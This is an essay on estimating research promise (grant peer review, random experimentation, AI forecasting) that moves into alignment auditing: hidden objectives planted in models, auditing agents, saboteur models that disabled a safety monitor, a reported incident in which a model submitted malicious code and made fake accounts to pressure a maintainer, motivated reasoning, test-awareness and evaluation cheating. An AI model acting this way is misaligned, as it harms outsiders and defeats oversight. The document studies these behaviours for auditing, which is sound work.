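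## Can promise be judged in advance?

Anyone who ranks hypotheses, divides a budget or compares two experiments has to estimate how likely each result is, what it would be worth and what it will cost before doing the work. Paul Feyerabend doubted that such estimates were possible. In 1981 he wrote that people who refuse to pursue an idea without some guarantee of its performance are "putting the cart before the horse", because only the research could provide that guarantee.

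Fischer replies that scientists, like investors and poker players, have to make decisions under uncertainty. They can't expect a guarantee, but an imperfect ranking can still help. In the example of ten rival explanations, placing the true one among the first three shortened the average search by more than half.

Feyerabend also had a stronger argument, which the philosopher Jamie Shaw took up in 2022. As Virmajoki explains in *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures* (2023), we judge a proposal by how well it fits what we already accept, but the research may overturn the belief we judged it by. Doctors dismissed the bacterial theory of ulcers because they thought bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach, and work on the theory showed that they could. If any standard can fail like this, it seems we can recognise worthwhile research only in retrospect.

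The argument shows that every standard can fail, but not how often. A doctor who ignored every theory that contradicted an established finding would have missed this one, but would presumably have avoided many mistaken ones. To know whether the standard is worth having, we would need to count both the correct theories it rejects and the mistaken ones, and Feyerabend's favourite example, Galileo, is only of the first kind.

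Virmajoki also discusses Alasdair MacIntyre's argument that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, because describing the concept would already be inventing it. Virmajoki replies that we can often judge an experiment without predicting its result. Nobody knows whether fusion power will ever be commercially useful, but engineers can estimate whether a planned experiment is good enough to answer that question. This is a good reply when there is a definite question, but it wouldn't have helped anyone judge the value of Röntgen's equipment before he discovered X-rays.

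For the other cases, Virmajoki proposes replacing predictions with scenarios of how science might develop, and asking which scenarios a given standard would prepare us for. Šešelja and Straßer, for example, want scientists to keep alternative theories in reserve in case an accepted theory runs into a crisis. This would prepare us for scenarios with a crisis but be wasteful in the others. But how much a funder should spend on the reserves depends on how likely a crisis is, a question Virmajoki deliberately sets aside.

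### Urgent science and luxury science

Shaw draws a more radical conclusion from Feyerabend's argument. Under his equivalence principle, we can treat all research proposals as "equally viable forerunners of success", which would make the choice between them a matter of taste. He limits the principle to what he calls luxury science, meaning research with no deadline set by a practical or moral need, such as testing for the Hawking radiation that black holes are supposed to emit. He thinks we can judge proposals in urgent science, such as developing a vaccine during a pandemic. As evidence, he cites studies that compare reviewers' scores with later success. He reads them as showing that reviewers can predict success to some extent less than five years ahead, but not further.

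Shaw's *Revisiting the Basic/Applied Science Distinction* gives two examples of the difference. Between 1900 and 1912, Planck, Einstein, Rutherford and Bohr worked out the physics that later made discharge lamps possible. Nobody funding them could have foreseen that motor cars would become popular and that their drivers would need lit roads. By contrast, Shaw thinks we can reasonably say that a cost-effective battery for commercial planes is possible within five years, because it needs no new aeronautics and because safety rules leave little room for surprises. He conjectures that this pattern holds generally, and says the five-year figure comes from his own "rough meta-study".

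Even if the equivalence principle is true, cost is still an important reason to choose one proposal over another. If all proposals have the same chance of success, five projects at $1 million each will produce, on average, five times as many successes as one project at $5 million, whatever that chance is.

The first of Fischer's two objections to Shaw's distinction is that basic research has deadlines too. If a project will produce nothing for decades, ambitious researchers will avoid it, and if too few remain, the project ends and its results may never arrive. Particle physicists worry that without a successor to the LHC there will be no machine on which to train the next generation. This is a good reason to want standards for choosing basic research, but it doesn't show that such standards are reliable.

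His second, better objection is that success is easier to predict when research responds to a well-defined need, because people can then divide the work into steps and check each one. He argues that a deadline alone doesn't help. Shaw partly concedes this, since he counts research as urgent only if we can predictably get the knowledge in time, which makes urgent science predictable by definition. In Shaw's example, a president demands, by next Saturday, a bomb that harms only foreign spies. The demand has a deadline but doesn't qualify as urgent science.

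The physicists' forecast that a powerful enough collider would find the Higgs boson or something in its place also supports Fischer. The question was about as far from practical need as any in science, but the forecast held for more than twenty years because it was well defined.

### What reviewers' scores predict

Expert panels at the US National Institutes of Health score applications for research grants. Each application gets a percentile rank among those reviewed by the same panel, with lower being better. Nintil's *grant peer review*, a literature survey on a blog, opens its case for peer review with the study that has by far the largest sample, 137,215 project grants funded from 1980 to 2008. Among applicants with similar track records in the same field and year, a score ten points worse was associated with 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. Without adjusting for track records,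 the difference in citations was about 20%, so most of what the scores predicted was information the panels could not have got from a CV.

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. Given one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the score identifies the more cited one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

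The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. Fang and colleagues also found that each additional point on the score went with 9.6 fewer citations on average. That difference is much smaller than the spread between individual grants, so the score is nearly useless for predicting how one grant will do. The difference matters more to a funder with thousands of grants. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 20, the better half averages 5 and the whole group averages 10. Funding the better half instead of drawing lots would then gain about 5 × 9.6 = 48 citations per grant, roughly a sixth of the full sample's average of 291. Some of that gain may be spurious because, as Fang and colleagues point out, recent grants tend to have better scores and papers in general now collect more citations.

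One proposal is for reviewers to identify only the top 20% of applications, and for the NIH to choose among these by lottery. Whether this is a good idea depends on whether the time it saves reviewers is worth losing a sixth of the citations, and so on how much we care about citations.

Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, object to this way of testing reviewers. Nearly all funded applications have good scores, so the data contain few of the bad proposals that reviewers are best at spotting. The few funded applications with worse scores are not typical, because the NIH chose them for other reasons. Applicants also revise their plans after the review, so reviewers scored a different plan from the one carried out. Lindner and Nakamura worked at the NIH centre that organises the reviews, but their points are fair, and each could make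 reviewers look worse than they are.

We can roughly estimate the effect of the missing bad proposals. If the score accounts for 1% of the variation among grants scored from 0 to 20, and the same straight-line relation continued up to 40, it would still be a weak predictor, accounting for about 4% of the variation over the wider range.

Smaller studies disagree with each other. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) found a moderate correlation between scores and citations in a programme that funded 227 of 2,063 applications. Fang and colleagues cite two studies of single NIH institutes, one of just over 400 renewed grants and the other of 1,492 grants, that found no correlation. A study of 400 grants would miss a correlation as weak as the one in the large sample (about 0.09) more often than not. A study of 1,492 would usually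 detect it, so chance is a less convincing explanation for that study's result.

Reviewers may also err in the same direction. In an experiment at a leading medical research university, 142 faculty members evaluated 150 randomly assigned proposals. Proposals that were one standard deviation more novel ranked 4.5 percentile points lower on average, and doubts about feasibility explained little of the difference. The experiment doesn't show whether novel projects are worth more than reviewers think. If they are, scores will undervalue the projects that Peirce wanted new money to support.

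None of these studies really tests Shaw's five-year limit. Citation counts for the large NIH sample run to 2013, 33 years after the earliest grants, but a single total mixes early citations with late ones. Citations are also a poor measure of knowledge. Reviewers and the scientists who cite papers often share tastes, so a reviewer's score might predict only how popular the work will be.

### Choosing experiments at random

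If scientists could not judge promise in advance, they would do as well by choosing at random. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science* (2022), Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman used simulations to compare choosing experiments at random with more deliberate strategies, such as choosing experiments that might refute a theory or that were unlike any earlier ones. The simulated scientists worked together to reconstruct a hidden pattern of several bell-shaped clusters in a multidimensional space. Each scientist was a neural network whose theory was a compressed summary of the data.

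Choosing experiments at random led to better theories than the deliberate strategies did. Dubova told the Santa Fe Institute, in *reassessing the scientific method*, that she found this weird, since we teach people to plan experiments that confirm, refute or decide between theories. Random choice probably did better because a scientist who follows a theory keeps to a small range of experiments and never sees what the others would show.

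*How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022) gives an example of random choice. A researcher studying how well people read charts would ignore every hunch about which charts work best, and randomly choose the kinds of chart to compare, the judgement people have to make, and the type of data. Even this researcher relies on some prior belief about what matters, because somebody has decided to vary the charts, judgements and data and to leave out things like the colour of the laboratory's carpet.

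Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, repeated the comparison on more psychologically realistic problems. They used four established models of how people sort objects, choose between gambles, name the ink colour of a printed colour word, and switch between tasks. They treated each model as the truth and used it to generate results. A simulated scientist began with ten evenly spaced experiments, fitted a statistical formula to the results, chose ten more, and repeated this for 50 rounds. The researchers then measured how badly the formula predicted the results of every possible experiment. They ran each combination of strategy and task 20 times, for 400 simulations in all.

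| Strategy | Which experiments it picks | Tasks where it beat random choice | Tasks with no clear difference | Tasks where it did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Those least like any already done | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Least confidence | Those whose outcome the formula is least sure of | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Model comparison | Those on which two formulas disagree most | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Falsification | Those where the formula will probably be most wrong | 1 | 0 | 3 |

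The model comparison strategy, which resembles Platt's strong inference, did worst. Its final error was between 1% and 39% higher than random choice's, depending on the task. Falsification was the only deliberate strategy to beat random choice, and it did so only in the task about gambles, where its error was about 2% lower.

Musslick and colleagues also blame narrow sampling, but their figures only partly fit this explanation. The least-confidence strategy collected the least varied results in all four tasks, yet it did about as well as random choice in three of them.

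I think the rules of the simulation explain more. The scientist always fits the same kind of formula and can adjust only its constants. When falsification exposes an error, the scientist cannot replace the formula with a better one, although Peirce valued refutations largely because they lead to the next hypothesis. Musslick and colleagues acknowledge that they left out this part of theory-building, which they consider the most challenging. Model comparison has a similar limitation. Platt's procedure works best when one of the competing hypotheses is true, but here the two formulas differ only in whether they allow the factors to interact, and neither is the true model. Experiments that distinguish between them therefore won't necessarily be useful.

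The scoring also favours random choice because it counts every possible experiment equally, and a random sample covers them in the same proportions. A researcher who wants to know what causes ulcers cares more about some stomach experiments than others.

The simulated experiments also all cost the same and varied only three to six factors, all of which were part of the model. Random choice is much less attractive when most experiments are irrelevant. If an effect appears in only 1 of 1,000 possible experiments, 500 random ones have a 39% chance of finding it (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Someone with a good reason to look in the right place might need only one. The simulations are a better argument for reserving some experiments for conditions that no current theory singles out, particularly when all the current theories are doubtful, though they don't show how many to reserve.

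### Forecasting which ideas will work

AI research allows a more direct test of foresight, because researchers can run two methods on the same benchmark and see which does better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts and language models could pick the better-performing of two competing ideas from conference papers. On pairs about language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that had been trained on 6,000 other pairs and could look up earlier papers was right 64.4% of the time. It reached 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs and about 64% on unpublished ideas. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, did not have this training and did no better than guessing. That result suggests that general ability and foresight are different things,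 though models have improved so much since then that it may no longer hold.

The experts' result looks very poor, but like the NIH panels, they had to judge ideas after the obviously bad ones had been dropped. An idea that reaches a conference paper has usually survived its authors' own doubts and early trials.

An accuracy of 77% is moderately useful. Suppose that exactly one of two ideas works and a laboratory tests them one at a time until it finds the one that does. Starting at random takes 1.5 tests on average, and starting with the forecaster's choice takes 1.23, a saving of 18%. At 64% accuracy the saving is about 9%, which is still well worth having if each test costs a million dollars and the forecast costs a few cents.

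*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether ideas that look good on paper still look good after someone has carried them out. Each of 43 researchers spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, which came from either an expert or a language model. Reviewers had preferred the model's ideas when they read only the proposals. Once the work was done, the model's ideas fell significantly more than the experts' in scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness, and their advantage disappeared. With only 43 projects, we can't conclude much about which source of ideas is better. But an idea's appeal on paper was clearly a poor estimate of how it would turn out, and an automated system that ranks thousands of its own ideas by appeal would have the same problem.

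### Estimates good enough to use

The evidence that reviewers can roughly rank proposals is much stronger than the evidence that they can estimate how much more one will yield than another. When an NIH panel ranks a large number of applications, those near the top do better on average. But the panel can't tell whether the best application is worth two or twenty times as much as the next one, and calculating expected gain requires that number. A few grants also account for most of the total research output, so a funder who misjudges them will misjudge most of that total. In the large NIH sample, the median grant received 116 citations, but the mean was 291 because a few grants received far more.

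Short-term forecasts are probably better than long-term ones, although the five-year limit is only Shaw's rough estimate. I would put more weight on whether the question is well defined. We can often foresee many years ahead that an experiment will answer a question, without knowing what the answer will be or how people will use it.

When the work is familiar, the time and money a test needs should be easier to estimate than its gains, since a team that has run the test a hundred times knows how long it takes. Time and money are harder to estimate for a machine nobody has built before. The expected cost of the Superconducting Super Collider, for example, more than doubled before Congress cancelled it in 1993. The grant studies don't test such estimates, because they measure what projects produced.

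Rough estimates are enough for some of the earlier rules. Suppose our probability for any hypothesis might be three times too high or too low. The ratio between two probabilities could then be wrong by a factor of nine. If one test takes two days and another takes two years, the second takes 365 times as long, so the quick test should still come first as long as its hypothesis seems at least a fortieth as likely as the other. When two projects would take about the same time, there is no such margin. If they also seem about equally promising, more deliberation probably won't separate them, and it would be better to start on one.

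## How audits of AI models find and test candidate goals

In an auditing game, researchers train a goal into a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the goal is, and see whether the auditors find it. A grant panel seldom gets such a check on what it missed, because most rejected proposals never go ahead. Auditing games provide much of the evidence about how auditors choose among candidate goals and where they waste effort.

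### One planted goal and four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced the method in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The goal they planted was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. They first trained a chatbot on invented documents about these flaws, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained the chatbot to exploit some of the flaws, and finally to keep quiet about doing so.

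The finished model also exploited flaws it had only read about, which helps distinguish between two candidate goals. A model with a collection of learned habits would show only those that training had rewarded, while a model that aims to please reward models would exploit any flaw it knew of.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three could examine the model's internal calculations and search its training data, while the fourth could only chat with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first three teams found the goal and the fourth did not. This suggests that access matters, but four teams are very few. If access made no difference and only one team failed, it would still be the fourth team one time in four.

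The game was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the training data included documents that described the flaws, and a team could find them by searching for the right topic. When a goal arises by accident, the training data may contain no such documents.

### Automated auditors and early fixation

Human auditors can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic built an AI agent that could play this one many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes the agent, which could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which translate some of a model's internal calculations into something readable. In one run, these tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by asking the model. But to win, the agent had to find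 the goal that explained odd preferences like this one.

The agent won 13% of the time. One of its main weaknesses was that it fixated on early hypotheses, as Chamberlin saw geologists do when they grew fond of their first explanation. The agent's early notes stay in its context and may shape every later question, even though it presumably has no fondness for its first explanation.

Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. More time does little for a run that is stuck on a wrong idea, but a new run may start with a better one. The same reasoning supports spreading effort among rival hypotheses.

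Pooling runs helped less than it could have. If each run succeeds independently 13% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.87⁴ = 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. Anthropic pooled many runs but had a success rate close to the 43% expected from four. Either the runs often made the same mistakes, or the combining agent often failed to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Both the single-run and pooled success rates may also be lower on an unfamiliar model, since Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game.

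Anthropic built another agent to search broadly. It held hundreds of conversations with a model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. However, a person then had to read the many worrying transcripts it produced, so some of the work moved from searching to checking. Anthropic's *Petri*, a free auditing tool, works in a similar way. Users write short instructions describing situations to explore, and AI agents expand them into conversations. Anthropic tried it on 14 leading models with 111 instructions.

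### Fifty-six models with secrets

One game can't show which tools help in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, and made one model for each combination.

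The auditor that Sheshadri and colleagues describe was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It kept a research log and a list of candidate behaviours. Each run ended after the agent had written 25,000 tokens (roughly 19,000 words). It then had to cut its list to ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

The researchers compared 13 sets of tools, running the auditing agent 16 times on each model with each set. Over the 11,648 runs, the agent wrote about 290 million tokens, not counting the tools' output. The researchers give no cost in dollars. The table shows the average success rates for some of the sets.

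| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus writing the user's messages with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any one of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus "honesty steering" | 22.3% |

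The three best tools all take the model out of its usual role. The model can continue a piece of raw text instead of answering a question (text completion), write the next message as if it were the user, or continue an answer whose first words the auditor has chosen (prefilling). These tools worked only when a second AI model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and gave the auditor the results. Honesty steering changes the numbers inside a model to push it towards honest answers, but in these audits it often made the model admit to faults it didn't have.

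Having the model write the user's messages was particularly useful for detecting one behaviour, praising the work of Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. An auditor who never claims to work for Anthropic will never see this. The model invented users who said they worked there, and the auditing agent then tried the same claim. With the weaker training against confession, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations. With ordinary chat, it rarely did.

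Results varied widely between models around these averages. Text completion with a helper succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models that were trained on conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. An auditor examining a real model doesn't know which group the model resembles, so a high average is a weak reason to rely on one tool.

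The scoring is generous too. A developer given ten guesses would still have to find out which was right, and an audit of a model with no hidden goal would also produce ten guesses.

### From evidence to hypothesis

Some tools that turned up good evidence didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons, and the simplest is that the agent neglected these tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never used it.

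Tools also distracted the agent. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of these runs, it used its questions to pursue ideas from the summaries that it almost never considered otherwise, such as that the model had a goal of self-preservation. Most of Petri's standard instructions concern dramatic opportunities for sabotage, but few of the planted behaviours were related to sabotage. A tool can therefore supply the early hypothesis that an agent then fixates on.

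In other runs the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this, but the agent took it for flattery. Another model faked its solutions by writing in the answers that the automatic tests expected. An interpretability tool pointed to features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Checking whether evidence supports a given hypothesis is fairly easy, but someone has to think of the hypothesis first, which Peirce called abduction. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025, so stronger auditors would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

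A distracting tool can still be worth using in some runs. One planted behaviour was withholding information from users who might harm animals, and another was agreeing with users who were wrong. With chat alone, the agent found the first in 60 of 64 runs and the second in 17. With Petri's transcripts, it found the first in 37 and the second in 41. If we treat the runs as independent, the agent would find the first behaviour 99.6% of the time and the second 46% of the time in two runs with chat alone. With one run of each kind, it would find them 97% and 74% of the time. One run of each kind is therefore the better choice for an auditor who doesn't know which behaviour to expect.

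### Reading the right transcripts

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the check Anthropic makes before it releases a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, they trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one of them changed it so that it detected nothing. An auditing agent then produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with these three models and two harmless ones, and a researcher had two hours to decide which of the five were saboteurs.

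The researcher identified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it combined them into summaries and average scores, which exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

For example, suppose 20 of 2,000 transcripts contain open sabotage and score 10 for misbehaviour, while the rest average 2. The sabotage raises the overall average by only 20 × 8/2,000 = 0.08, which is easy to miss if harmless models also behave erratically, as these did. Someone who reads the highest-scoring transcripts first, much as the researcher did, will find the sabotage within minutes. To find rare behaviour, auditors should rank the transcripts by score and read from the top, because an average mostly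 reflects the ordinary ones.

In larger searches, even the flagged transcripts are too numerous for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth because it left out a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that showed them.

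This follows Peirce's advice to start with the tests that take the least effort, and it spared Claude from reading about 52 times as many transcripts. But the second stage can't recover anything the first stage discards. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four is a small number to check against, since a search that missed one incident in five would still find all four 41% of the time.

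### Narrowing a distribution over goals

The auditors in these games ended with a list of guesses or a verdict. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, instead keep a probability distribution over the objectives they consider and update it as evidence arrives.

Suppose two candidate objectives are equally probable at first. A model with the first objective would prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and a model with the second would do so 60% of the time. Each time the model prefers answer A, the odds in favour of the first objective rise by a factor of 0.8/0.6 = 1.33. The probability of the first objective rises to 57% after one such observation and 81% after five.

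Bou and colleagues do this with a continuous range of objectives. They assume that a model scores a text by measuring many features of it, multiplying each by a weight, and adding up the results. They then compare a model's answers before and after training to make it less toxic. If R₁ and R₂ are the scores of the new and old answers to the same prompt, the probability of preferring the new one is

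1/(1 + e^(−α(R₁ − R₂))),

where α controls how consistently the preference follows the scores. At the start, each weight is centred on zero with the same uncertainty. The researchers divide the pairs of answers into five equal rounds, and the distribution at the end of one round becomes the starting point for the next.

The distribution narrowed in every round. To test whether the estimated objective was useful, the researchers trained another model to pursue it. The first round's estimate fitted the evidence so far, but the model trained on it learned to avoid toxic words by producing broken, repetitive text. With later estimates, the model reduced toxicity about as much as one trained on the true objective.

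The narrowing is easy to overrate. The researchers measure it by the log-determinant, the logarithm of the distribution's overall volume, which fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five. This total covers every weight. If there are 2,048 weights, matching the width of the model's internal states, the uncertainty about each one shrank by only about 16% on average. A narrow distribution can also be wrong. If the true objective isn't a weighted sum of these features, the distribution may still narrow around the closest weighted sum.

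The tests used models of at most 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, and objectives that the researchers already knew. The method also uses evidence in whatever order it arrives. It would probably narrow the possibilities faster if it chose prompts for which the remaining objectives would lead to different responses.

### Asking the model

Asking a model about its goals takes far fewer resources than any of this. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) asked each model 50 questions, such as what makes it different from other AI assistants, and collected four answers to each. They chose this method partly because a full audit by an agent is expensive and produces a single verdict, while 200 short answers give a rate they could compare across hundreds of versions of a model.

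A model with no hidden goal may still claim to have one when asked. When Prasanna and colleagues put their most direct request for a hidden goal to such a model, it often invented one, usually about keeping users engaged or promoting the fictional company that had supposedly built it. They also trained a model to imitate a teacher with no planted goal. Up to 16.5% of this model's answers matched the planted behaviour of forming emotional bonds with users, and the same proportion matched self-promotion. For the other twelve behaviours, the rate never exceeded 1.5%.

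A vague, familiar confession should count for less than a specific, peculiar one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal of getting users attached to it. If a model with this goal always confesses to it and a model without it does so 16.5% of the time, one confession raises the probability only to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.165) = 40%. For a stranger goal with the same 10% starting probability, which models with the goal confess to 65% of the time and models without it 1.5% of the time, one confession raises the probability to 83%.

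A denial can be even weaker evidence. After the stronger training against confession, the models in AuditBench admitted their behaviour in about 1% to 2% of answers. If a model with such a behaviour admits it 1% of the time, a denial lowers the probability that the model has it from 10% to 9.9%.

Prasanna and colleagues made self-report more useful by training fresh copies of Llama to imitate the secretive models' answers to everyday requests. When asked the most direct question, the secretive models confessed in about 22% of answers on average, while the copies confessed in 65% at their peak. The copies seem to have picked up the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it. The method worked much less well when the copy was a smaller Llama model or when the original had received the stronger training, so it is promising but not yet dependable.

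### Replaying an incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a simulated network with real internet access. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute says the attack did no real-world harm. It had to explain behaviour that nobody had planted in the model.

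Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the institute's 43 runs with the model. At that rate, an auditor who did only five runs would have seen no unsanctioned actions 31% of the time.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The model might have made an honest mistake, or it might have been set on finishing the task and reached whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. Good evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it in the first case but made little difference in the second. Both explanations predict the attack and the talk of personas, so the original record wasn't enough to tell which was right.

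Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, distinguished between the hypotheses by replaying the scene with different evidence. On long tasks, the model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue. Another AI model simulated the internet so that nobody could be harmed. In separate copies of the same situation, the researchers asked the model directly whether the attack would hurt anyone.

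After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. This is strong evidence against an honest mistake. It also shows that a model's self-reports can mislead, since an auditor who relied on them here would have predicted no attack.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which they rightly find worrying. But it did not attack in the other 22, and a model that wanted to do damage for its own sake would have little reason to stop when told. The pattern fits a model that will do nearly anything to complete its task unless someone explicitly forbids it. With only 25 samples, the true rate of disobedience could be from about 3% to 31%.

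The model's arguments support the same reading. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants also keep these files, so the file is not evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random errors would have sometimes favoured the opposite conclusion. They call this motivated reasoning and suggest that training which rewards finishing tasks may have caused it, though they had too little information about the training to check.

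The replay has its own weakness, because its internet really was simulated, and a model that noticed this would have had less reason to avoid attacking. The researchers therefore left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of the replays. They also ran 100 new scenarios to see how common such attacks are. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs in these scenarios, its reasoning included a statement that its tools were returning fabricated results, compared with less than 10% of runs for Mythos 5.

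In those scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Anthropic may have improved its models' behaviour, but the later models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Either change would lead to fewer attacks in tests, so more scenarios of the same kind won't distinguish between them. Auditors would need scenarios that the newer models don't recognise as tests.

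The models' stated reasons for holding back are somewhat informative. Mythos 5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account, while Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. If these were the real reasons, removing the obstacles would make Mythos 5 attack more often but change Mythos 5.1's attack rate little. Auditors could test this prediction without relying on what either model writes.

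### Testing a suspicion without accepting it

A candidate goal can be worth testing even when there is hardly any evidence for it. Suppose a model's reasoning during training raises the odd possibility of giving the expected answer, instead of the one the model believes is right, so that training won't remove its honesty. The model seems to dismiss the idea but then gives the expected answer anyway.

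This behaviour would fit both a model that was protecting its values and one that simply gave the answer its trainers expected, so it would be poor evidence for either. It would still be a good reason to build a test for whether models protect their goals from training, even without accepting that they do. A model that protected its goals would undermine developers' main method for correcting it, and developers could run the same test on every later model, which would spread the effort of building it.

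In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed case of sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part in the research. These refusals leave open whether the models would do the work honestly if they agreed to it.

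## Ranking candidate AI goals: a worked example

Suppose a company's coding assistant has begun to alter the automatic tests that check its programs, so that faulty programs pass. The company asks its auditors what goal the assistant is pursuing. This case, its numbers and its application of Peirce's rules are invented, except for steps credited to a named source. The behaviour is common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

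The auditors think of four goals that would explain the altered tests, and design an experiment for each.

| Candidate goal | Probability | Auditor-days | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high grade | 0.45 | 6 | Set tasks where the grader and the user want different things |
| A pleased user | 0.30 | 2 | Have users say that they would rather hear about a failure |
| Least effort | 0.20 | 1 | Set tasks where altering the tests takes more work than fixing the program |
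| Long-term influence | 0.05 | 10 | Give the assistant chances to protect its future position at the expense of its grade |

An assistant that wanted long-term influence would also want high grades, because developers retrain or withdraw systems that score badly. We assume for now that exactly one candidate is correct and that the experiments never give wrong results. The auditors accept a goal only when the experiment for that goal succeeds, because they may have left a goal off the list.

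### The quickest search

If the auditors test the goals from most to least probable, the search takes 6 + 0.55 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 7.85 days on average. Dividing each goal's probability by the days needed to test it gives 0.2 for least effort, 0.15 for a pleased user, 0.075 for a high grade and 0.005 for long-term influence. Testing in that order takes 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.05 × 10 = 6.1 days on average, and the search has a 50% chance of ending within three days.

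The order of the first two hardly matters, because starting with the pleased-user hypothesis adds only a tenth of a day. It matters more that the auditors do the one-day experiment properly. When Peirce gave his advice about easily refuted hypotheses, he added that we should hold them "in good faith" while we test them.

A well-chosen experiment can find the answer faster than checking the four goals one by one in any order. Suppose the auditors spend a day telling the assistant that some of its work will not be graded. If it wants a high grade or long-term influence, it has no reason to alter the tests in ungraded work. If it wants to please the user or save effort, it has as much reason as before. The two results are equally probable, so the experiment yields a full bit of information. The search then takes an average of 5.6 days: 1 for the experiment, 3.5 for the first pair and 1.1 for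 the second. The experiment saves time if it takes less than a day and a half.

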